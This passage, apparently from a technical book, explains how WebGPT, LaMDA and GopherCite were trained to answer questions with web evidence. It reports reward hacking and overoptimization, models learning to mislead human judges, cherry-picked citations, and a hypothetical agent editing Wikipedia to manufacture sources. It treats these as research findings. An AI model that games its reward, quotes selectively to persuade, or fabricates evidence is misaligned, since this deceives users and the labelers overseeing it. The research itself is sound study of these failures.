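If $s_i$ is a state summary and $a_i$ is the command the person issued in that state, behavior cloning minimizes

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

For instance, if the model gives the recorded command a probability of 0.2, that example adds 1.61 to the loss, which falls to 0.69 if training raises the probability to 0.5. Each summary contains everything the model needs for its next decision, so a demonstration with 20 commands provides 20 separate examples. The written answer is the label for the final step.

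Minimizing this loss is like following the policy gradient with a weight of 1 on every recorded action, so a demonstrator's careless search counts as much as a well-chosen one.

Nakano and colleagues trained GPT-3 models of three sizes (760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters) to imitate the demonstrations. To measure progress cheaply, they scored the models' answers with a reward model trained on a separate set of human comparisons. If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, people should prefer it about 73% of the time.

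Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the score by about 0.13, and doubling the number of parameters raised it by roughly 0.09, though the second trend was noisier. With a gain of 0.13, the higher-scoring answer would be preferred only about 53% of the time. If the demonstration trend continued, raising the score by a full point would take nearly eight doublings, or more than a million demonstrations. This rough projection extends far beyond the data, but it suggests that collecting more demonstrations would have been an expensive way to improve the answers.

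Nakano and colleagues tuned how many times the cloned model went through the demonstrations and how much randomness it used in choosing words, judging the results by human ratings and reward-model scores. This closed much of the gap they had first seen between the cloned model and one trained further with reinforcement learning. Comparing against a poorly tuned clone would have made reinforcement learning look more useful than it was.

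The choice of when to stop training also shows that copying people well and answering well are different goals. The team held out about 4% of the demonstrations to check how well the model predicted commands it had not trained on. The reward-model score for the model's answers usually kept rising after these predictions stopped improving. The team therefore stopped training based on the score, after two to five passes through the data, depending on the model's size.

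Randomness matters partly because a cloned agent can get stuck. In *MolmoWeb*, Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to operate websites from screenshots, also by copying recorded actions. When it always chose the most probable action, it sometimes kept clicking the same spot or scrolling without making progress. Allowing some randomness raised its success rate on a set of live website tasks from 61.4% to 68.5%.

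### A test on trivia questions

Nakano and colleagues also tested the largest cloned model, which had no training on human preferences, on TriviaQA. WebGPT writes paragraphs, but TriviaQA answers are names or short phrases, so they trained a second copy of GPT-3 on only 256 questions to extract a short answer from WebGPT's text. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same questions to answer from memory, without WebGPT's text.

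The table gives the percentage of exact matches. "Repeated questions" also appear in TriviaQA's training set, while "new questions" have neither their wording nor their answer in that set. UnitedQA-E was a system specialized for trivia questions.

| System | All questions | Repeated questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 from memory | 58.7 | 75.9 | 39.0 |
| GPT-3 with the cloned WebGPT's answer | 69.5 | 86.3 | 52.4 |
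| UnitedQA-E | 68.9 | 89.3 | 44.3 |

Access to WebGPT's answers raised the score by 10.8 points overall and 13.4 points on new questions. UnitedQA-E did better on repeated questions, which Nakano and colleagues attribute to its training on far more TriviaQA questions. A hybrid version of UnitedQA scored 70.5 overall, slightly higher than WebGPT.

Only 143 of WebGPT's demonstrations involved TriviaQA, so it must have learned most of its browsing skill from questions that call for long explanations. The comparison with UnitedQA is uneven because WebGPT used far more computing power and could search the live web, while UnitedQA worked from a fixed collection of documents. The comparison with GPT-3 shows the value of browsing but not whether demonstrations were the best way to teach it.

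### LaMDA's corrected replies

In *LaMDA*, a paper on Google's family of language models for conversation, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to correct replies the model had already written, whereas WebGPT's demonstrators researched each question from the beginning. The crowdworkers read each reply and decided whether it made a factual claim that needed checking. If so, they searched for evidence, rewrote the reply to fit what they found, and added links to any web pages they used. This produced about 40,000 annotated turns from 4,000 conversations.

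LaMDA learned two tasks from these records. The first was to write a search query from the conversation and its own draft reply. The second was to use the search result as well to write either a corrected reply or another query. For example, if the draft gives the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age as 31 and the search returns 35, the model should change the number. The first word of each output marks whether the text goes to the search tools or to the user. The model keeps searching until it replies to the user or reaches a fixed limit.

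In another LaMDA example, a user asks about the Australian sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. LaMDA drafts a reply saying that she inspired Joan Miró, which is implausible because her first solo exhibitions came in the early 1970s, after Miró's main period of activity. The model searches for the two names together and finds nothing to support the claim. Its final reply drops Miró and mentions Gascoigne's earlier practice of Japanese flower arrangement, with a link to the source.

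LaMDA therefore searches to check a draft, while WebGPT searches before it writes an answer. LaMDA's data may also have had an advantage over WebGPT's, because each example began with a statement the model had written and showed how a person would fix its factual mistakes. Ordinary demonstrations, like Ross's recordings of his own driving, contain few examples of recovering from mistakes. However, crowdworkers corrected LaMDA's statements and did not take over after a bad search.

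After this training, known sources supported 73.2% of the LaMDA replies that made claims about the outside world, and 65% of the replies that needed a citation included one. Crowdworkers with access to search still wrote much better replies. Thoppilan and colleagues described collecting such data as expensive, slow and complex, and found that progress was limited to simple questions of fact.

### The cost of recording people

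OpenAI released most of its comparisons between answers, but not the demonstrations, the interface or the trained models. Qin and colleagues therefore had to build their own versions, and they reported in more detail how they collected demonstrations. They employed 23 people to search and write, and eight experts to check the results. The searchers could not find enough information for 26.2% of the questions, and the checkers rejected a quarter of the collected examples. The remaining 5,500 averaged 22.9 actions, 2.5 queries and 3.3 opened pages.

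*WebGLM* (2023), which describes a cheaper question-answering system, argues that WebGPT's reliance on expert annotation is too expensive for wide use and that its browsing is slow. GopherCite, DeepMind's 2022 system for answering with quotations, used no browsing demonstrations.

One way to save money is to let a model produce the recordings. Gupta and colleagues tested this by giving 2,700 tasks both to people and to an agent built on one of Google's Gemini models, then training the same model separately on each set of recordings. On the live website tasks mentioned above, the model succeeded 35.4% of the time when trained on the human recordings and 53.0% of the time when trained on the agent's. The agent's recordings also led to better results on two other benchmarks.

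Gupta and colleagues suggest two reasons. People explore unfamiliar websites and take detours, which the model learns to copy. The Gemini agent also worked from a structured text description of each page, which may have led it to take more direct and consistent routes. *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (2026) raises a related problem with raw recordings in general. They are long, noisy and full of details specific to particular pages, so a model may learn those details instead of a skill it can use elsewhere.

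Human recordings may still be useful for harder tasks. Fan, Wan and colleagues (2026) collected 31,725 of them in *WebChain* and argue that automatic methods often miss complex, valuable tasks. The MolmoWeb result is compatible with this, because Gupta and colleagues kept only successful attempts in their main set of agent recordings, so a task the agent could not complete would leave no example to copy. These experiments also mostly concern tasks such as shopping or filling in forms on websites, and human judgment may matter more for WebGPT's task of researching an explanation.

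### The ceiling on imitation

Behavior cloning has a more basic problem that even unlimited demonstrations would not fix, because it rewards similarity to the demonstrator and not the quality of the answer. In one published demonstration, on why society considers certain words "bad", the demonstrator quoted a Dictionary.com page and repeated its claim that a certain racist comparison dates back "hundreds of centuries", which would mean tens of thousands of years. The answer matches its source, but a model trained on answers like this one would learn to repeat such mistakes.

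Imitation also makes it hard for a model to surpass the people who gave the demonstrations. If it copied them perfectly, judges should prefer its answers to theirs about half the time. Nakano and colleagues thought a model trained this way might do slightly better than the demonstrators by being less erratic, but they did not expect it to surpass them by much.

In practice, a clone can fall well short of this ceiling. When Qin and colleagues compared their 10-billion-parameter system with people, judges rated its answers as equal or better only 32.5% of the time. To see how much of the gap came from searching, they gave the system passages from other sources. The figure rose to 45.5% with passages that people had found, and fell to 25.5% with passages from a single search using the original question. The cloned searcher was therefore better than a single search, but its result was closer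 to that baseline than to the result with human searching.

In its summary of the project, OpenAI says that demonstrations taught the model to use the browser and that human feedback made its answers more helpful and accurate.

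## Preference models on whole answers in WebGPT

After behavior cloning, Nakano and colleagues trained WebGPT on judgments of finished answers. Contractors read two answers to the same question, each with its supporting quotations, and chose the better one. A reward model learned to predict their choices.

### Judging answers by their quotations

The contractors made 21,548 comparisons, 98% of them on ELI5 questions. Each took about 10 minutes, so the full set took roughly 3,600 hours, more than twice as long as the demonstrations. The answers came mostly from 175-billion-parameter models at various stages of development. The team had collected many of these comparisons to evaluate its models and did not want to waste them, so it put them all into one dataset.

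WebGPT must quote its sources mainly so that labelers can check its answers. Deciding whether a claim is true can take expertise and a long search, and two people may reach different conclusions. Judging whether a passage supports the claim is easier, and every labeler can follow the same procedure. Jacob Hilton, one of WebGPT's lead researchers, explains in the interview *AI Safety Concepts Writeup* that if people cannot tell whether an answer is true, they cannot give useful feedback, and the model will keep making the same mistakes.

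The full procedure for a comparison had these steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not be answered.
2. Read the first answer and its quotations, and rate the trustworthiness of the sources it relies on.
3. Mark how well supported each claim is and how relevant it is to the question.
4. Do the same for the second answer.
5. Compare the answers on unsupported claims, irrelevant material, useful information and coherence.
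6. Rate which answer is more useful overall, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

Labelers counted a claim as supported if a reliable quotation backed it or if it was common knowledge. They did not have to do their own research. For the final rating, Nakano and colleagues suggested a rough order of priority: unsupported claims, whether the answer addressed the core question, further helpful information, coherence and correct citation, and irrelevant material.

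For most of the project, labelers had to complete every step in only 10% of comparisons, and in the rest only the final rating was compulsory. Training used only the final rating and ignored the difference between "better" and "much better", so each ten-minute comparison produced one of three training labels (A, B or a tie). The team also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy.

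These labels were also noisy. Two labelers agreed 73% of the time, and a labeler and a researcher agreed 74% of the time, where a case in which one person chose a tie and the other had a clear preference counts as half an agreement.

### Turning comparisons into a score

To build the reward model, Nakano and colleagues took a cloned GPT-3 model and removed its last layer, which produces word probabilities. They then trained the model to output a single number $r$ for a question, a set of quotations and an answer. The gap between two answers' scores determines how likely people are to prefer one of them:

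$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A gap of 0 means an even chance, and a gap of 1 gives the 73% preference mentioned earlier. Nakano and colleagues call this an Elo score, after the rating system for chess players. Only gaps have a meaning, because adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction. The training loss for one comparison is

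$$L = -\,y \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-y)\log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the labeler chose A, 0 if the labeler chose B, and 0.5 for a tie. If the model scores A one point above B and the labeler chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the labeler chose B, it is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other.

Doubling the number of human comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%, while doubling the number of parameters raised it by only about 0.4%.

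### Reinforcement learning on the score

Nakano and colleagues then used PPO to train the cloned model further. In each episode, the model browses, stores quotations and writes an answer, and the reward model scores the result. If $q$ is the question, $c$ the quotations and $y$ the answer, the reward for the whole episode is

$$R(\tau) = r(q, c, y) - 0.02 \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

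The sum covers every token the model wrote, including its search queries and other commands. $\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}$ is a frozen copy of the cloned model. The team stopped training the largest model at a KL divergence of about 12 nats (natural-log units) per episode, where the penalty lowered the reward by 0.24 points.

The query-rewriting agents of 2017 needed an entropy bonus to keep their choices varied. Nakano and colleagues left it out because the KL penalty serves the same purpose in a way they considered more principled. It pulls the model towards the cloned model, which already browses sensibly, rather than towards giving every token the same probability, which is an arbitrary target for language.

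The reward model's input contains no record of the search, such as the queries, the pages that the model opened and abandoned, or the number of actions. Browsing affects the score only through the quotations it produces, so two episodes with the same quotations and answer get the same score, even if one took five actions and the other ninety. Within an episode, only PPO's critic gives some browsing actions more credit than others.

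Nakano and colleagues found that the answering step explained slightly more of the variation in reward-model scores than all the browsing steps together, although browsing took far more steps. Full episodes are slow, so after each one they added 15 short episodes in which the model wrote a new answer from the same quotations. This roughly halved the number of full episodes needed for training. The short episodes contained no browsing, so a large share of the training signal taught the model only to write better answers.

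The three attempts at the *Blade Runner* question show what this signal favors. WebGPT needs a stored quotation to answer, so suppose that attempt B quotes a line about Nourse's novel. Labelers should prefer A, because its quotation gives Dick's place of birth. The choice between B and C is harder because neither quotation supports its answer. B's is about a different author, and C's shows only that Dick lived in Berkeley. A labeler who knows that Dick was born in Chicago would choose B. But labelers do not have to look this up, and a hurried one might choose C's wrong answer because its quotation is at least about the right man.

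### Best-of-n sampling

The reward model can also improve answers without further training of the policy. In best-of-n sampling, which Nakano and colleagues also call rejection sampling, the model attempts the question $n$ times and a program returns the answer that the reward model scores highest. This takes more computation each time someone asks a question. With up to 100 actions per attempt, best-of-64 can take 6,400 browsing actions to produce one answer.

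The reward model that picks the winner cannot fairly measure how good the winner is, because the winner may owe its place to one of the model's errors. Nakano and colleagues therefore trained a second reward model on separate comparisons and used it to score the answers that the first one chose. They also found a way to avoid sampling a new set of answers for every value of $n$. They sampled $N$ answers once, ranked them with the first model from worst ($S_1$) to best ($S_N$), and computed

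$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, R^{\mathrm{val}}(S_i)$$

where $R^{\mathrm{val}}$ is the second model's score. The fraction is the probability that answer $S_i$ would win if a program drew $n$ of the $N$ answers at random. With four answers and $n = 2$, there are six possible pairs. The best answer wins three of them, the next wins two, the third wins one and the worst wins none, so the weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. The resulting estimates predicted human preferences well up to $n = 64$. Nakano and colleagues expected them to become too optimistic for much larger $n$, because the second model has errors of its own.

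Selecting the highest-scoring answer also passes on any bias in the reward model. Of 64 answers the cloned model gave to "What does a wedding look like?", 20 contained "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture. Eight noted that there is no standard wedding. The answer with the highest reward-model score was one of these eight, but it said there is no typical *American* wedding.

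### What people preferred

The table gives the main results for the 175-billion-parameter models. The third column converts each percentage into the equivalent gap on the reward model's scale. Ties count as half a preference.

| Comparison | People preferred the first | Equivalent gap in score |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 against the human demonstrators | 56% | 0.24 |
| Best-of-64 against the top-voted Reddit answer | 69% | 0.80 |
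| Best-of-64 against the cloned model | 68% | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning against the cloned model | 58% | 0.32 |

The first result matters most for choosing a training signal, because it exceeds the 50% that a perfect imitator would score. Nakano and colleagues took it as evidence that human feedback was essential. The margin is modest, and OpenAI describes the model's factual accuracy as similar to the demonstrators', so labelers probably preferred its answers for other reasons.

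For the Reddit comparison, the team removed the citations from WebGPT's answers and hired new contractors, who received only brief instructions. An earlier system for long answers had beaten the Reddit answers only 23% of the time, although it used much less computing power. Nakano and colleagues still put more weight on the comparison with demonstrators, because many Reddit questions get only a few low-effort answers and because people post there for simple, original explanations, which the labelers were not asked to judge.

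If extra demonstrations kept improving the cloned model at the same rate, matching best-of-64's gain of 0.75 points would take nearly six more doublings of the data.

Nakano and colleagues also tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to elicit common misconceptions. They scored each answer for truth and for informativeness, because a model could avoid every falsehood by declining to answer. Of the best model's answers, 75% were true and 54% were both true and informative. This was better than GPT-3 of any size but worse than people. They had cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens and removed incomplete sentences, which accidentally left about 3% of the answers empty. Empty answers counted as true but uninformative, so they may have slightly raised the 75% figure.

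With a prompt that encouraged caution, GPT-3 answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, whereas WebGPT almost always tried to answer. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself. But it also answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true, because it had quoted an unreliable source. Nakano and colleagues suspected that such mistakes arose because WebGPT's training questions came from ELI5 and were rarely designed to mislead.

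### Why sampling beat reinforcement learning

Both methods optimized the same score, but best-of-64 gained more than twice as much as reinforcement learning. In Buck and colleagues' system, too, choosing among many attempts had helped more than training the policy. Nakano and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that sampling uses more computing power per question and that it suits an unpredictable environment such as the web, because the system can visit many more sites and judge afterwards which visits were useful. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post about the mathematics of best-of-n, also gives the extra browsing as a possible reason, and notes that even best-of-4 gave a significant improvement.

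Best-of-n may also have benefited from the source of the comparisons. Most of the answers that labelers compared came from cloned models, with or without best-of-n, so the reward model was trained on the kinds of answers it would later score in best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards new kinds of answers, on which the reward model's scores may be less reliable. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning, while best-of-n needs almost none.

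Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n did not help much. When Nakano and colleagues applied best-of-n to both the reinforcement-learning model and the cloned model, people showed little preference between them. One possible reason is that both methods optimize against the same reward model, so using them together exploits the same errors further. Another is that reinforcement learning makes the policy's attempts more alike, which leaves best-of-n less variety to choose from. The team left reinforcement learning out of the models in its main evaluations, although it judged the method useful when less computing power is available for each question. The best version of WebGPT therefore used only behavior cloning and best-of-n selection with the reward model.

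### Overoptimization

Measuring how far a policy exploits a reward model's errors requires new human judgments at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels, then trained policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

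The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n, true quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, so the decline is more gradual.

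Some of the gap between the scores would appear even if the reward model's errors were pure noise, because picking the highest-scoring answer favors answers whose scores are too high. If the errors vary as much as true quality does, and both are normally distributed, an answer that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point better than average. But such noise would only slow the improvement, whereas Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. The proxies must therefore have had other kinds of errors that the policies could exploit.

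The KL divergence of best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 3.2 nats for best-of-64. WebGPT's reinforcement learning went to about 12 nats and gained less than best-of-64. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so they warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. OpenAI's post estimates that, in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats.

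Gao and colleagues' experiments involved no browsing, and in them reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score than best-of-n. This fits the idea that best-of-64 did so well in WebGPT partly because it could browse 64 times, though the two projects differ in other ways.

The KL penalty did not make the proxies harder to exploit. For a given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows theoretically that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not especially rare, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty and still be no better than the starting model. Removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for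 Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy without one.

A policy trained on WebGPT's comparisons can raise its reward by writing longer answers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a reward model on the comparisons that OpenAI had released, then used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model against it. The average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the reward gain remained. The reward model favored length more strongly than the labelers had. Labelers preferred the longer answer in just 55.7% of the comparisons, but within sets of answers to the same question, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length.

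Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting model to its starting point 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on the learned reward. These judges may themselves favor longer answers. The Llama model was far smaller than WebGPT's largest and had no browser, so these figures do not show how much of WebGPT's improvement came from length.

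Overoptimization remained a problem after WebGPT. *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture accompanying Lambert's textbook *The RLHF Book*, describes it as common and uses OpenAI's trouble in 2025 with an overly flattering model as an example. Expert testers had noticed that something felt wrong, but OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for flattery.

Gao, posting as leogao on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, pointed out that the experiments with a gold model measure how far a reward model departs from its labels, but not how far the labels depart from what people really want. The second gap may be harder to close.

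### References that persuade

WebGPT's labelers see the quotations that the model stored but not the pages it left out, so their labels can depart from what people want. If nine pages contradict a claim and one supports it, an answer that quotes only the supporting page can look well supported. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure therefore rewards cherry-picking, meaning the choice of sources that labelers will find convincing even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. This is a different problem from citing a source that is wrong. A better reward model would not remove the incentive to cherry-pick, because it would predict the judgments of the same misled labelers more accurately.

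OpenAI expected that citations would eventually not be enough for judging factual accuracy, and saw early signs of cherry-picking in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. To study this, Nakano and colleagues wrote skeptical, neutral and affirming questions about 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions. The neutral question about carrots asks whether they help people see in the dark, while the affirming one asks how many carrots a person should eat to do so. Affirming questions seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often, but with only 60 questions the team could not be sure. The wording had no clear effect on whether the models rejected a misconception, and all the models rejected misconceptions more often than they endorsed them.

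This is weak evidence of cherry-picking. A search about how many carrots to eat will tend to return pages that share the assumption, so a model not trained on preferences might give the same answers. The experiment also did not compare models before and after such training, which could show whether the reward had an effect.

Stronger evidence came later, from a task without web search. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human preferences to answer questions about long passages, and gave people three minutes to judge each answer. People approved more of the models' answers after this training, but the answers were barely more accurate. With a reward model specific to the task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Some of the persuasive wrong answers quoted selected fragments of the passage,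 so even judges who checked the quotations could be misled. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the answers became more accurate, and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

An agent with more freedom on the web could create its own evidence. Nakano and colleagues give the example of a model that can fill in forms and edits a Wikipedia article to produce a reliable-looking source. Even if no demonstrator had done this, reinforcement learning would probably strengthen the behavior if the model discovered it. The team considered this risk very low for WebGPT because it cannot fill in forms.

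Nakano and colleagues propose debate as a remedy, in which models learn to find evidence both for and against a claim. In the *Blade Runner* example, one side could quote the sentence about Dick's years in Berkeley, and the other could reply with the sentence that gives his birthplace as Chicago. The labeler would then see both passages without searching for either. This depends on the opposing side finding the contrary evidence and on the labeler recognizing which passage settles the question. Nakano and colleagues did not test debate in WebGPT. Wen and colleagues note that most research on such aids for human judges, including debate, has not tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

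## GopherCite and answers backed by verified quotes

GopherCite, which DeepMind published soon after WebGPT, learned to read Google results for the user's question, write an answer and support it with an exact quotation, but did not learn to search. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) studied how well a model can support individual claims, and treated the searching that WebGPT and LaMDA had learned as complementary. GopherCite's training signal came from people who judged whether a quotation supported a claim, and researchers now apply the same test to agents that browse for themselves.

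### From a question to a page

The program sends the user's question to Google, adding at most a filter, such as restricting the search to Wikipedia for many short factual questions. Google returns up to ten pages. Many are too long for the model to read in full, so the program keeps the part of each page around the snippet that Google displayed. WebGPT writes its answers from a few short passages that it has chosen, while GopherCite reads up to about 4,000 tokens of text that it did not choose.

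GopherCite is built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. For each question it writes up to 64 answers, each from a single page, taking the pages in turn. A reward model then picks the best answer, as in WebGPT's best-of-n sampling. Picking an answer also means picking a page, so the reward model makes up for some of the searching that GopherCite cannot do. But if none of Google's first results contains the answer, GopherCite cannot reword the question and search again.

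### Forcing the quotation to be exact

GopherCite writes its answer and evidence as one string with three parts: a claim, the title of a document and a quotation from it. Markers made of percent signs and brackets separate the parts. In one example, the claim is "A Great Dane dog.", the title is "Scooby-Doo", and the quotation is the sentence from that article that lists the cartoon's characters. Since the model writes from left to right, the probability of the string splits into two factors:

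$$P(\text{answer, evidence} \mid q, c) = P(\text{answer} \mid q, c)\; P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{answer}, q, c)$$

Here $q$ is the question and $c$ is the text of the retrieved pages. The model generates a claim first and then a quotation to support it. Menick and colleagues claim only that the quotation helps a reader check the answer, not that it reveals why the model gave that answer.

GopherCite uses constrained sampling to guarantee exact quotations. A small program tracks which part of the output the model is writing. The model can generate any token in the claim, but in the quotation the program blocks every token that would produce text not found in the retrieved pages.

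Suppose a page contains the phrases "Dick was born in Chicago" and "Dick was living in Berkeley", and the model has quoted "Dick was" so far. It gives "born" a probability of 0.3, "living" 0.1 and all other words 0.6. The program removes the other words, which leaves "born" with 0.75 and "living" with 0.25. (This ignores two further options, since the model may also end the quotation or begin a new fragment.)

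WebGPT's browser made a similar check after the model had written a quotation, whereas constrained sampling prevents inexact quotations as the model writes. The first version of the constrained sampling program was incomplete, so during reinforcement learning Menick and colleagues also subtracted a penalty of 2 for automatically detectable faults, such as an inexact quotation, a wrong title or an empty claim.

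The mechanical checks do not ensure that the quotation is the right one. Trajectory C, which answers "Berkeley" and quotes a genuine sentence about Dick's years there, passes all of them. Human raters judged whether a quotation supported a claim.

### From prompted answers to a reward model

Menick and colleagues considered human demonstrations a standard but expensive way to start training, so they had Gopher produce the first examples itself. They used few-shot prompting, putting a few worked examples in the model's input and letting it continue the pattern. For short factual questions, they wrote the prompt examples in the new format. For ELI5 questions, Gopher wrote only the claim, and a program found the most similar passage on the page. Contractors then picked out the good answers from tens of thousands of candidates.

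The raters judged each answer in two ways. An answer was plausible if it would be a reasonable reply to the question in a conversation. It was supported if the quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. Two examples show how the ratings come apart:

- To a question about a town in West Yorkshire on the river Aire with a rugby league team, GopherCite answered "Castleford". The quotation said that Castleford has such a team but mentioned neither the county nor the river. Raters marked the answer plausible but not supported.
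- Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that does. The quotation said exactly this, so the answer was supported, but it was not a plausible reply because it explained nothing.

Raters then chose the better of two answers. They had to prefer an answer that was both plausible and supported over one that was not. Otherwise, the instructions favored helpful, fluent answers with less to read. This preference for short evidence may have limited the incentive to write long answers that Singhal and colleagues found in WebGPT's comparisons.

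Only raters who usually agreed with the researchers contributed training data. In the first screening, 24 of 100 crowdworkers reached the required 85% agreement, and the pool eventually grew to 113 people.

The team repeated the following steps four times for short factual questions and twice more for ELI5, adding new ratings each time.

1. **Collect and rate answers.** The best current model answers questions, and people rate the answers.
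2. **Train on the good answers.** Gopher learns to reproduce answers that raters marked both plausible and supported. In the final version, it saw 5,151 such question–answer pairs in only 60 training steps. Afterwards, it quoted perfectly about 75% of the time without constrained sampling. Menick and colleagues stopped early to keep the model's answers varied.
3. **Train a reward model.** A model with 7 billion parameters learns from 33,242 pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. It also learns to predict whether each answer is both plausible and supported, and the two errors count equally.
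4. **Optimize against the reward model**, either by choosing the best of many answers or by reinforcement learning.

People wrote example answers to train WebGPT, but for GopherCite they judge the model's own answers, and the model learns to imitate the best ones.

The team built 5,817 of the 33,242 pairs from FEVER, a dataset of claims that people had checked against Wikipedia, instead of collecting them from raters. A program turned a claim into a question such as "Is it true that Roman Atwood is a content creator?" and paired the answers "yes" and "no", both with the same quotation. In other pairs, both answers were the same, but one had random sentences as its evidence. These pairs taught the reward model to compare a claim with its quotation instead of rewarding answers that merely sounded right. The researchers rated 50 of the pairs and agreed with the automatic labels 87% of the time.

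Like the raters, the reward model sees the question, the claim and the quotation, but not the rest of the page. Reinforcement learning then used A2C with this loss:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{A2C}} + \alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The second term is the usual KL penalty, measured here from the supervised model, with $\alpha = 0.1$. Every token the policy writes belongs to an answer or its evidence, so the policy cannot learn to choose queries from this signal.

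### How often people accepted the answers

The table shows the percentage of questions for which most raters judged the answer both plausible and supported, with 90% confidence intervals. The short factual questions come from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers that people found in Wikipedia.

| Method | Natural Questions (115) | ELI5 (121) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, first answer | 50.4 ± 7.7 | 36.4 ± 7.2 |
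| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9 ± 7.5 | 46.3 ± 7.5 |
| Supervised model, best of 64 | 80.0 ± 6.1 | 57.9 ± 7.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (ELI5: best of 16) | 74.8 ± 6.7 | 66.9 ± 7.0 |
| Human answer and evidence | 83.5 ± 5.7 | – |

Reinforcement learning improved the first answer by about 10 points on both Natural Questions and ELI5. Using the reward model to choose among 64 answers from the supervised model improved results by almost 30 points on Natural Questions and more than 20 on ELI5. As in WebGPT, the reward model was more useful for choosing among answers than for training the policy.

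The table's results for combining the two methods are less clear. On Natural Questions, the combination scored 5.2 points lower than the supervised model with the same selection, but the gap is only six questions and the intervals overlap. Like Nakano and colleagues, Menick and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning made the answers less varied. They also trained the policy on four ELI5 questions for every one from Natural Questions, which may explain why the combination did better on ELI5. There, however, the RL model's answers became less plausible as the number of samples grew, which may be a sign of overoptimization.

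The best system scored within four questions of the human answers on Natural Questions. Raters also rejected about 19 of the 115 human answers, so a score of 100% was probably out of reach. The researchers filtered both question sets heavily, and they chose 64 and 16 samples because those numbers worked best, which may have inflated the results slightly.

Direct comparisons with human answers were less favorable. Raters preferred the best system's answers 49.5% of the time on Natural Questions and 42.9% on ELI5, where the human answers were top-voted Reddit answers. Menick and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with WebGPT's because they used different raters and kept only Reddit answers that linked to a source, which made the human answers stronger.

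### Declining to answer

GopherCite can also decline to answer, returning "I don't know" when the reward model scores its best answer below a fixed threshold. Raising the threshold reduces coverage, the share of questions it attempts, but should improve the answers that remain.

When GopherCite attempted only 70% of the questions, raters accepted more than 90% of its answers on Natural Questions and more than 80% on ELI5, up from 80% and 67% when it answered every question. Using the reward model's score to decide which questions to skip worked better than using the probability the language model assigned to its answer. A plausible reason is that the probability of a text depends on its wording as well as on the evidence for it.

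Declining questions raises these percentages but also discards some acceptable answers. GopherCite would answer about 80 of 100 Natural Questions acceptably if it attempted them all. If it attempts 70 and gets 63 right, it declines 30 questions, about 17 of which it would have answered acceptably. On ELI5, the same calculation gives about 11 of 30. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a bad answer is than no answer. An operator can set this balance by changing the threshold, without retraining the model. WebGPT instead learned from demonstrations when to avoid a question, so the model itself determined when to decline.

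This comparison with the human baseline also favors the model, because the people who wrote the baseline answers had to attempt every question.

### Supported but false

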